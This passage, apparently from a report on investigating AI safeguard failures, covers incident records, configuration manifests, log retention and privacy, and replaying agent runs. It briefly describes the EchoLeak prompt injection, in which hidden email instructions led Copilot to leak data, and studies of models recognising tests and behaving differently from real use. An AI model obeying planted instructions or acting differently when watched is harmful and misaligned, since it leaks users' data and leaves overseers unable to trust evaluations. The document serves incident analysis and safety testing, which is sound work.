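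Published investigations probably overrepresent visible faults for the same reason. Suppose a company has 50 faults that users notice and 50 that they don't, and it publishes reports on ten of the visible faults and one of the hidden ones. Someone who read all eleven reports would conclude that users notice about 90% of faults, when they actually notice half.

The number of published failures is also a poor measure of which company is safest. Most of the detailed material here comes from Anthropic, and The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by a rival about its own safeguards. A company that investigates or publishes less will seem to have fewer failures. Even Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of its August report. A Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the report wrote that the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment,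 and that the company could have published a less specific account of it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considered the disclosures moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a serious problem on its own, because it had found the security incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

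Early explanations deserve particular caution. OpenAI published its explanation of the GPT-4o failure four days after it began the rollback, and xAI published its explanation of the Grok failure three days after it took Grok's account offline. Anthropic published its July explanation a week after it began its search, then withdrew an important part of it after studying the transcripts properly.

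## What an incident record has to contain

Anthropic could correct its first explanation of the break-ins because it had kept the transcripts. A transcript would not be enough to investigate the complaint from Dublin, since it doesn't contain the experiment arms, the router's choice or the filter version. The company has to save those separately when it handles the request, before anyone knows there will be a complaint.

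### Which records reveal which causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of a failure into three groups and identifies which records would reveal each cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its system prompt, and its scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and connects it to tools). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking an input, misreading it or choosing a bad plan. "Cognitive" here describes behavior and doesn't imply that models think as people do.

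| Record | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|
| User prompts, web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| Logs of filters and other scaffolding | System |
| The model's written reasoning, answers and actions | All three |
| Times, identifiers and location | All three |
| System documentation and change logs | System |
| Exact version, temperature and seed | All three, mainly by allowing a reconstruction |
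| Tool versions, tool state and tool errors | Contextual |

Ezell and colleagues apply this to only one case, EchoLeak. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker obtain private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything. Outsiders could tell that Copilot's software had missed both the instructions and the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those two faults may need different fixes. The intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning might show which happened, although written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

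The paper recommends that an incident report include the exact model and system version, the settings, and logs with sensitive parts removed. The company should also keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, and give them to investigators on request.

### One request from Dublin, field by field

The list can be more specific for a chatbot that gave an answer its safeguards should have stopped. Here is a possible record of the Dublin request, with invented values.

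| Field | Dublin record | Failure it would help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID and time | req-7f3a, Tuesday 13:40 UTC (2:40 p.m. in Dublin) | None directly, but it prevents a search under the wrong hour |
| Exact input | 5,000 tokens, stored separately | Earlier turns that made the request look harmless |
| System prompt | Hash 9c41…, web search on | Wording that makes the model readier to answer |
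| Model snapshot | main-2026-07-14 | A new model behind an old name |
| Serving build | Build 5512, 8-bit weights | Compression or rounding |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, seed 48213 | An unlucky draw |
| Router | Default model, rule 12 | A sensitive message that went to the wrong model |
| Experiment arms | A2 and B1 | A fault that only some accounts have |
| Region and age rules | Ireland, adult | A limit that applies only elsewhere |
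| Memories | Two, stored separately | A memory that suggested an innocent reason |
| Tool results | One web page, with a saved copy | A malicious page, or one that has since changed |
| Output filter | Version 41, score 0.62, threshold 0.70 | A harmful answer that scored too low to block |
| Output before and after filtering | Identical | A filter that cut or replaced the model's text |

With these values, the engineer has to consider only one configuration instead of 16. She still can't tell from a single record how often that configuration fails.

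The company has to save the model's input after applying the last template, because the visible conversation may differ from what the model received. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes this problem in LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. The program's live log shows the fully formatted prompt, which can differ from the saved chat history, but the log disappears unless someone saves it.

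Recording only that web search was on is too vague, because the model may never have searched. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often an agent used a tool, with what arguments, how much the tool returned, and when the result entered the context. This advice is for experiments that compare agents with and without a tool, but an investigator needs the same facts.

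The filter's score is most useful when the filter didn't block the answer. A log that lists only blocked answers would have no entry for the Dublin request. The score shows the engineer that the filter came fairly close to blocking the answer and that a lower threshold would have stopped it. A score of 0.05 would have shown that the filter had a blind spot, which no reasonable threshold would have fixed.

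*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) recommends a similar record for regulated software development. This "run artifact" holds the starting state, the path the agent took, the settings and the result of every check. An auditor doesn't need the model to write the same code again to find out why a company accepted it. The record is enough to establish which safeguard let an answer through, but an engineer still has to rerun the request to find out whether a different system prompt would have prevented the answer.

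### The configuration manifest

Most of these fields have the same values for millions of requests, so the company doesn't need to write them out each time. It can keep a configuration manifest, a list of every component in use with its version. It can identify each version by a hash, a short code computed from a text or file. The same content always gives the same hash, and any change almost certainly gives a different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file contains one threshold or a whole model.

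The company then hashes the manifest itself, and each log line stores only that hash and the values specific to the request, such as the seed, the memories and the filter's score. Software has to put the manifest into a standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, as *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) explains, two manifests with the same content could get different hashes because of spacing or the order of the fields. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (2026), a database design for local governments, saves space in a similar way by storing each model configuration and prompt template once and linking every message to them.

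A manifest with 20 components at 100 bytes each takes up 2 KB. Even if all 1,152 configurations from the first count of the Dublin case were in use, their manifests would fill only 2.3 MB.

The engineer can compare two manifests to see what changed before she runs any tests. Suppose she reruns the Dublin prompt on Thursday, and Thursday's manifest differs from Tuesday's in three of the 20 components: the app build, the output filter (version 42 replaced version 41 on Tuesday at 14:00 UTC) and the threshold, which the company lowered to 0.60 on Wednesday. She can set the other 17 aside. She can then score the saved answer with both filter versions, without running the model. If both score it 0.62, the lower threshold explains why the product now blocks it.

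A large product's manifest may list 200 components instead of 20, and 40 of them might change over a few months. The engineer can then run the prompt with the old versions of half of those 40 and the new versions of the rest. If the failure appears, its cause is among the old versions, and if not, it is in the other half. Six rounds are enough to narrow 40 components to one, since 2<sup>6</sup> is 64. If the prompt fails 3% of the time on the old configuration and never on the new one, 157 runs per round give her at least a 95% chance of completing all six rounds without a mistake. That is about 940 runs, compared with 115,200 for trying every configuration a hundred times.

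This search works only if the old versions still exist and one component is responsible. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes together, and halving the list of changes could separate those that cause trouble only in combination.

A company can also compare the manifest it meant to deploy with one computed from what is actually running. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proposes this check because a test of the answers alone can miss a wrong component. The deployment passes only if

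*h*(*M*<sub>expected</sub>[*c*]) = *h*(*M*<sub>observed</sub>[*c*])

for every component *c*, where *h* is the hash. In July 2025 such a check could have caught the old instructions that xAI's code brought back into Grok's input, provided that the software hashed the text it really sent. If it copied the hash from the deployment plan, the two manifests would always match.

The filters that Anthropic left off for eleven months are a harder case, because it is easy to leave an absent component out of a list. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that raises an alert when a model call runs without a guardrail. It compares this platform with other tracing and evaluation platforms and reports that none of the others had a built-in way to verify that a guardrail was present and active on a given call. The paper is promoting its own platform, so the comparison may not be neutral.

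### Old versions and altered logs

A hash is useless if nobody can find the text that produced it. Programmers use version control to keep every past version of their code, along with who changed it, when and why. A company can do the same for prompts, filter policies, router rules and thresholds. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies this practice to the definitions of coding agents. Version control has to cover settings too, because a setting turned off Anthropic's filters. The company also has to keep old filter models, or the manifest will refer to a file that no longer exists.

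*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a filter system for agents, records the policy version with every decision it logs. It can also run a "shadow" policy, which judges the same traffic without blocking anything. Before adopting a threshold of 0.60, an engineer could use a shadow policy to see which answers that threshold would have blocked. Cases where the shadow and live policies disagree are worth reading, but they don't give an error rate, because either policy may be wrong.

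Engineers mostly trust their own logs, but a court or an auditor may not. An administrator can edit an ordinary database without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record *r<sub>i</sub>* gets a code that depends on the one before it,

*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *r<sub>i</sub>*),

so a change to one old record changes every later code. If the company gives the latest code to an outside party every evening, it can't quietly rewrite anything from before that evening.

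*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored records tamper-evident. The paper's system, also called NovaFabric, signs and timestamps the record of each agent run and adds it to an append-only log. In the paper's tests, the system rejected all three kinds of tampering, and its comparison tool found all 140 changes planted in recorded runs.

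A tamper-evident record can still be false or incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. NovaFabric also drops events if its storage fills up, because its recorder is designed never to delay the agent. In tests it captured every model call, but its records were on average only 65% complete, measured against the kinds of evidence each scenario called for.

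### What tracing standards leave out

Many developers already record each step of a request with tracing software, and most such tools follow an open standard called OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what software should record when it calls a model, including the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed if there was one, the number of tokens and the reason the answer ended.

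By default, OpenTelemetry traces leave out system instructions, messages, tool results and retrieved documents because these are large and often sensitive. Developers have to opt in to record them. For live products that handle a lot of data or sensitive text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. A developer who keeps the defaults can therefore see which model responded, but not its input or output.

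OpenTelemetry's conventions have no fields for the filter version, the router's rule, the experiment arm or the region. A developer can detect some router switches by comparing the model requested with the model that answered, but can't tell why they happened. The conventions are marked as in development, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for them. Later versions may have more fields.

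Microsoft's tracing library can now record each guardrail check as a separate entry under the model call or tool call it protects. For agents, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) goes further with a sample log entry for one tool call, which lists the agent's version, the version of the policy that allowed the call and a hash of the context.

Adding fields to an incident record doesn't help a developer who lacks the information to fill them in. Someone who builds on OpenAI's API can log her own system prompt and filters, but OpenAI doesn't tell her which version of its safety classifiers ran. A provider could close much of this gap by returning the hash of its manifest with every answer, as OpenAI's deprecated fingerprint does for the serving setup. The hash wouldn't reveal what the components were, but the developer could use it to tell that two answers came from different configurations and cite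 it when she reports a problem.

### Storage, secrets and privacy

Storing all of this is inexpensive. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million messages a day, each with 5,000 tokens of input, 500 tokens of output and 1 KB for the other fields. At four bytes per token, each record takes 23 KB, and 30 days of records take 69 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage costs about $1,400 a month. If 3,000 of the input tokens are a system prompt that the company stores only once, the total falls to 33 TB. Backups, indexes and security would multiply the bill, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of running the model.

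Agent sessions take more space to record because the agent resends the growing history to the model at every step. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) released full records of 10,056 agent sessions with 241,674 model calls, about 24 per session. If each call adds 4,000 tokens to the history, storing the whole input every time takes 4.8 MB per session, while storing each new piece once takes 0.4 MB.

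Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A complete record contains the system prompt, the router's rules and the filter's thresholds, all of which would help someone trying to get past the safeguards. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programs, in which investigators examine sensitive parts on the company's premises or through a special API. A company can also give an outsider the hash of a filter policy now and show the text to a court later, which can check that the text matches the hash. Anyone could guess a threshold such as 0.70 from its hash by trying every likely value, so the company has to combine the threshold with a secret random number before hashing it.

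Privacy is the hardest of the three, because the exact input is both the most useful field for debugging and the most personal. It may include a user's medical history, messages from a connected email account and memories from other conversations. Gretz and colleagues recorded test runs instead of customers' sessions, and note that capturing the full content of live traffic generally requires explicit consent.

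### How long companies keep conversations

Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Willison mentions in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI's API outputs also had a 30-day limit. Either company may have changed its retention periods since.

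Keeping records for 30 days is enough for the Dublin user, who complained within a week or so, but not for slower investigations. Anthropic published its explanation of the Claude Code problems 50 days after the first change. By then, a company with a strict 30-day limit would have deleted the records from the first 20 days.

Both companies also offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which they store no content unless the law requires it. If such a customer reports a failure, the provider may have nothing to examine. The customer can keep its own logs, but those logs won't show which filter ran. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict limits on who qualifies, which could at least reduce misuse.

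On 13 May 2025, a federal judge in New York, Ona Wang, temporarily overrode OpenAI's deletion rules by ordering the company to keep all its output logs. The order came in a copyright lawsuit that the New York Times had filed against OpenAI in late 2023. Willison pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, calling it an "overreach".

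Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats were more likely than others to contain evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If users who had obtained copyrighted articles deleted their chats more often, the surviving chats would understate the problem. The same could be true of safety failures, since someone who got forbidden help has a good reason to delete the conversation. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that OpenAI asked for a change to the preservation order a few days later, but the court refused because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

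The two sides eventually reached an agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving new logs for accounts linked to a list of website domains. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, which dated from April to September 2025.

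A chat from Dublin would not be in that archive, because Ireland is in the European Economic Area. Even for an American user, the order required only "output log data". Those logs could show what ChatGPT wrote, but the order did not require OpenAI to save the filter version or the experiment arm.

### Keeping less

A company can reduce the privacy risk by removing personal details before it stores a record. This works best for text with a fixed format. NovaFabric's corrected rules removed all 14 types of planted passwords and keys and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged. A user's account of an illness or a divorce has no fixed format, and it may be what led the model to answer. Since even a small rewording can change a prompt's failure rate, rerunning a redacted prompt may be weak evidence of how the model responds to the original.

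Another option is to ask users who report a bad answer for permission to save the full record, including memories and tool results, for as long as the investigation lasts. OpenAI's feedback form already lets users include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the logs. Asking permission respects privacy better than the court's order did, but it captures only failures that users want to report.

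Keeping a random 1% of conversations avoids that bias, and would still leave a million records a day from the imaginary chatbot for estimating failure rates. But it is a poor way to investigate single complaints, because the record would be missing 99 times out of 100. If a failure has happened 20 times, the chance that the company has kept at least one example is 18%.

Companies can also keep suspicious cases longer, as Anthropic does with violations it detects. Ezell and colleagues would extend this to risky settings, such as agents that make purchases or read about weapons, even when nobody has reported a problem. But companies usually use a filter to identify suspicious cases, and a guardrail failure is often a case that the filter missed. The Dublin answer scored 0.62 and passed, so it would have been lost if only blocked answers were saved. Saving every answer that scored above 0.40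 would have kept it, but not an answer that scored 0.05.

These methods work better together, because the text and the configuration don't need the same retention period. The company could keep the 1 KB of other fields for a year and delete the text after 30 days, unless a user reports it, a filter scores it highly or the random sample includes it. For the imaginary chatbot, a year of those other fields would take up about 37 TB. They are still personal data, since they include an account, a time and a country, but they reveal much less than the conversation.

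If the Dublin user complained after three months, the user could supply the visible conversation and the company could supply the configuration. The engineer would still need to know whether the user's copy was complete and genuine. She could check this if the company had kept a hash of each turn and each memory, computed with a secret key so that nobody else could guess the text from the hash. An altered turn would not match its hash, and a hash with no matching text would show that the model had read something the user never saw.

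## How well recorded incidents can be replayed

Suppose the company has kept everything in the Dublin record, including the old filter, the two memories and the saved web page. The engineer can then replay the request, taking some parts from the record and rerunning others, and what she can learn depends on which parts she reruns.

### Playback, re-execution and resampling

In playback, the software returns the recorded output at every step instead of running the model. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. An engineer can see which safeguard, such as the output filter, let the harmful answer through, and can also find bugs in the code that connects the components. Playback can't show whether the model would write the same answer again.

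In re-execution, the model runs again with the recorded configuration and seed. If batch-invariant arithmetic was used in both runs, the model should produce the same harmful answer, token for token. A match is good evidence that the record contains everything that affected the answer. If the answers differ, something is missing from the record or the arithmetic has changed.

Re-executing an incident with one part changed can mislead an engineer about its cause. Suppose she removes one of the two memories, keeps the seed, and the model refuses. The refusal doesn't show that the memory caused the original answer. The model refuses this prompt 97% of the time, and almost any change to the input can shift the token probabilities enough to change the answer, so deleting a comma might have produced the same refusal.

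To resample, she restores everything the model read and runs it many times with new seeds. If 30 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the failure rate is probably between 2% and 4%. If only 10 of 1,000 are harmful when she removes the memory, the memory probably raises the rate, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.1% of the time. She still can't tell whether the original answer would have been harmless without the memory.

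### Replaying 71 failed agent runs

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and databases that later steps depend on. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Liu and Lu measured how well replays of agent runs match the originals. They took all 71 failed runs from an old collection in which a GPT-4o agent wrote code to do tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for email, payments, music and so on. They reran the agent's recorded code in a fresh copy of AppWorld, twice under each of two conditions.

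One condition restored the declared settings, including the seed. The other also reset the random generator to that seed before every step. A replay counted as a match only if both attempts matched the original.

| What had to match | Declared settings only | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
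| Verdict alone | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The verdict is whether the agent completed the task, as scored by the benchmark, and how many tests it passed. One run was too slow to finish under either condition, so its final state is unknown.

Most of the mismatches in the first row came from logins. AppWorld uses the random generator when it creates a login token, so a generator at a different point in its sequence produces a token with a different expiry time. With only the declared settings, 25 replays printed different expiry text, but 24 of them ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original. The gap between the two conditions therefore shrinks from 26 runs to 4 when printed output is ignored.

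The printed text matters if a live model will continue from where the replay stops, because the model reads that text, and even small differences in wording can change how often a model fails. Someone who only wants to know what the agent did to the database can ignore it.

The other four mismatches were real differences in the phone app's data, but the verdict was the same, so a developer who compared only verdicts would have counted these replays as perfect.

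### Hidden state

A replay can also pass every check and still differ in its hidden state, meaning anything the checks don't cover that affects later steps. In one of the 71 cases, the replays under both conditions matched the original on printed output, database changes and verdict. Liu and Lu then added an identical call to each replay, requesting a password-reset code. Both calls returned the same response but wrote different data to the database. The replays' random generators were at different points in their sequences, and the difference disappeared when Liu and Lu aligned the generators before the call.

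Two different reset codes may both work, so that difference could be harmless. A difference in login tokens in the same case was more serious. The agent had logged in 20 times, which produced the same token every time in one replay and 20 different tokens in the other. Liu and Lu logged out with the latest token and then tried the earliest one. AppWorld rejected it in the first replay, but in the second it was still valid and could change a playlist. An engineer checking whether an agent could misuse an old login would have gotten opposite answers from two replays that had passed the same checks.

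The study covers one old version of one benchmark. Its replays ran recorded code without new model calls, so they can't show how often hidden state would change what a live agent does. Liu and Lu also chose the hidden-state case because it was informative. When they replayed 12 runs from a different benchmark, they found no discrepancies, so the problem may be less common elsewhere.

A related experiment shows that replays can all match one another and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed script continue from it. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when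 20% did. They differed because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. The hashes of the states were identical anyway, since a hash covers only what was saved. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

The final grade was the same in all of these replays because the script retried each failed call. A model might have reacted differently to an extra error message, but the experiment didn't test that.

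A developer who rents a model may not be able to re-run a call exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model with the same input and seed, and none of the repeats matched the original answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeats matched. Four calls is a tiny sample, but the result fits the earlier evidence about seeds and batching.

### Replaying up to a chosen point

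Engineers often want to know whether a new safeguard would have stopped an old incident. They can't find out through pure playback, because it returns the old safeguard's output whatever the new code does. Running everything again isn't a reliable test either, because the model may not repeat the dangerous request.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, September 2026) describes software, also called Chronicle, that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. An engineer then chooses which of these steps to run live with new code, and the software returns the recorded output for the rest. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

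In one test incident, a user asks an agent to trade about $1,000 of stock. The agent's tool treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000, worth about $190,000. Cut-point replay returns the model's recorded order and runs the trading tool live. The test fails with the old tool, which makes the same bad sale, and passes with a new tool that limits order size and blocks the sale. Developers can run this test after every code change without paying for any model calls.

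For all six of Chronicle's incidents, cut-point tests correctly failed the faulty code and passed both the fixed code and code with harmless edits. Tests that played back every step failed all three versions because the new code never ran.

Chawla and Koul also planted 192 small faults in the fixed tools to check whether the tests would detect them. The cut-point tests caught 51, including every fault that let the recorded unsafe action through. Of the 141 they missed, 110 did not change the tools' behavior on the recorded input, so no test based on that recording could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check. Tests built from a recorded incident therefore protect well against a repeat of that incident but provide little information about how the tools handle other inputs.

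These results show that the mechanism works, but they don't show how well it would work in a large product. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together. Each incident had only three steps and used simple stand-ins for the models. Hidden state is a problem here too, because a recorded output is reliable only if it depends on the recorded input alone.

For the Dublin request, a cut-point test would run each new version of the output filter on the saved harmful answer. But the model might phrase the same content in a way that scores 0.55, below even the lowered threshold of 0.60. The engineer should therefore also save some of the harmful answers from her resampling to test the filter on.

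### A fix or a lucky sample

A fix to the model, its prompt or its context is harder to test because the model has to answer again, and a better answer may come from the fix or from chance. *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents that work on web tasks, using 536 failures collected by running 200 tasks on three agent systems.

The SymTrace method records each run's task, starting state, settings, and every exchange with a model or a tool. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and compares each new request with the recorded one. It returns the recorded result if the requests match and stops if they don't. At a chosen step, it lets the agents continue live, with or without a correction.

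SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when the researchers simply started the task again. In 52.4% of cases, all three attempts reproduced the failure, compared with 41.4% for fresh starts. The improvement is modest partly because most failures began early. In 71% of cases, SymTrace could replay only two or three events before the live part began. When it could replay at least nine, its advantage over a fresh start grew from about 10 percentage points to 26. In some cases the outside world had also changed, such as when Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but returned an error during the replay.

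Luan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again, no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with advice from a critic model | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to the last step, no guidance | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay to a random step, no guidance | 1 | 3.7% |
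| Replay to a suspicious step, with guidance about the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

Giving agents feedback worked no better than restarting them without it, so many apparent repairs by such methods may be luck. In one case, agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They didn't find the data in any attempt. In one fresh run they still gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a repair. Runs could also fail by chance. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once when the researchers reran them three times without changing anything.

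The 20.1% in the last row is good evidence that targeted guidance helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the guidance and how much from choosing a better step. Separating the two effects would have required replaying the same suspicious steps without guidance.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a control of this kind, which they call a placebo. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the same agent continue five times. They also restore the run to the same moment and let the agent continue five times after its original action. The correction's score is

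*ρ* = (successes after the correction)/5 − (successes after the original action)/5.

If the agent succeeds four times after the correction and once after its original action, the score is 0.6. On average, this comparison cancels out the agent's own chance of recovering and any effect of the restart. A single incident is still weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 21% of the time. Canale and Soulis average over 62 incidents, which greatly reduces the noise. The best of 13 models scored about 0.51 with its corrections, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

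ReplayRCA works only for failures that happen nearly every time. Of 143 candidate runs, Canale and Soulis kept the 103 whose outcome was stable when they replayed the original action. They would have excluded the Dublin request because the model behaves correctly 97% of the time without any correction.

To test the fix, the engineer can replay the request 300 times with the old system prompt and 300 times with the new one, changing nothing else. At a 3% failure rate, the old prompt should produce about nine harmful answers. If the new prompt produces none, the fix has probably worked, since a prompt that still failed 3% of the time would give 300 clean runs only about once in 9,000 tries. But if the old prompt doesn't fail either, the replay has lost something that mattered in the original, and the clean runs with the new prompt don't show that the fix worked.

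Engineers can't always test every step of a long agent run this way, because the computation needed grows with the number of steps. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small program to predict which steps matter most. The five steps it ranked highest included about 93% of the steps that replay had identified as most important, so engineers could focus their replays on those.

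### Testing new versions on old incidents

A company can keep its solved incidents in a regression suite, a set of tests it reruns whenever it changes the product. In ordinary software, developers can often work out which tests a change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show this. A new instruction about tone might alter the agent's refusal of a chemistry request, so the company has to rerun the whole suite or accept some risk.

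Each test also needs many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that tests of agents should return "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to tell a real decline from noise. It estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per test. That may be optimistic, because by the earlier formula a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs on each version. Even at 100 runs per test, a suite of 50 complex tests costing $5 to $15 per run would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time. In the paper's experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough cut the number of runs by 78%.

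Rules for ordinary agent tests can be too lenient for safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time "flaky but acceptable". That pass rate may be fine for booking a restaurant, but a product that refused to help with a weapon only 95% of the time would help with one in 20 requests. The handbook also recommends 50 to 100 runs for security tests. If the Dublin failure returned at its old rate of 3%, 50 runs would miss it 22% of the time and 100 runs 5%.

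Old recordings also become less useful when the company replaces the model. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped coding agents partway through their tasks, rebuilt their environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over early, it chose a different next action about three quarters of the time. The same model did so 6% to 35% of the time, depending on the model. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states still applied, and the rest resulted from actions the new model had not taken.

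Gonuguntla also tried to predict from old logs whether an agent would succeed after a switch to a new model. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. This is weak evidence, because there were only five such cases and the small models in the study solved almost none of the tasks. The high rate of divergence is stronger evidence that new models need a live or simulated environment instead of old tool results.

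Instead of replaying old recordings, a company can use a shadow run, which works like a shadow filter policy but tests the whole new version on copies of live requests. The new version receives current memories and web pages, so the company doesn't have to reconstruct them. But the company can't let a shadow agent act freely, or the user's emails might go out twice. The shadow run may also never include the Dublin question, which a regression suite can test every time.

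### Rerunning real conversations

OpenAI has tested a method that lies between a regression suite and a shadow run. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a model that was not yet in use at the time of the conversation write the next answer. Another model checked these answers for 20 kinds of bad behavior, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real use after the newer model's release. Some of these tests were retrospective, but for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the real rates.

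When the real rate of a behavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The simulation's largest error involved GPT-5.4 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Although OpenAI had both the model and the conversations, its replay system still differed from the live product, and those differences caused most of the largest errors, not changes in what users asked. Without them, the largest error would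 have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are the hardest part to recreate. In a separate test on about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions, another model simulated the tool results. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

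A random sample of conversations is a poor way to check a rare incident. If one conversation in 100,000 contained the Dublin question, a sample of 1.3 million would include about 13 that did. If the model generated one new answer to each and failed 3% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would be only about one in three. The sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

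### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A replay can also fail to reproduce an incident because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary safety and capability tests and 5.4% of conversations from real use. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real use. This is encouraging for replays of real conversations, but the researchers warn that even small differences from the live product can reveal that a session is a test. For example, a replayed agent session might contain an outdated clock or a tool that returns suspiciously neat results.

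Models can also behave differently when tests are more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, revised simulated safety tests to look more like real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then went along more often with harmful requests that were part of routine work, while GPT-5.5's behavior became less worrying. An artificial test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The revisions also made the scenarios more gradual and the requests less blunt, so the models' awareness of the test may not explain all of the change.

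The newest models make this problem harder. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the model's "low rates of misbehavior" were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly. How much awareness of being tested distorts results therefore seems to depend on the model and the test.

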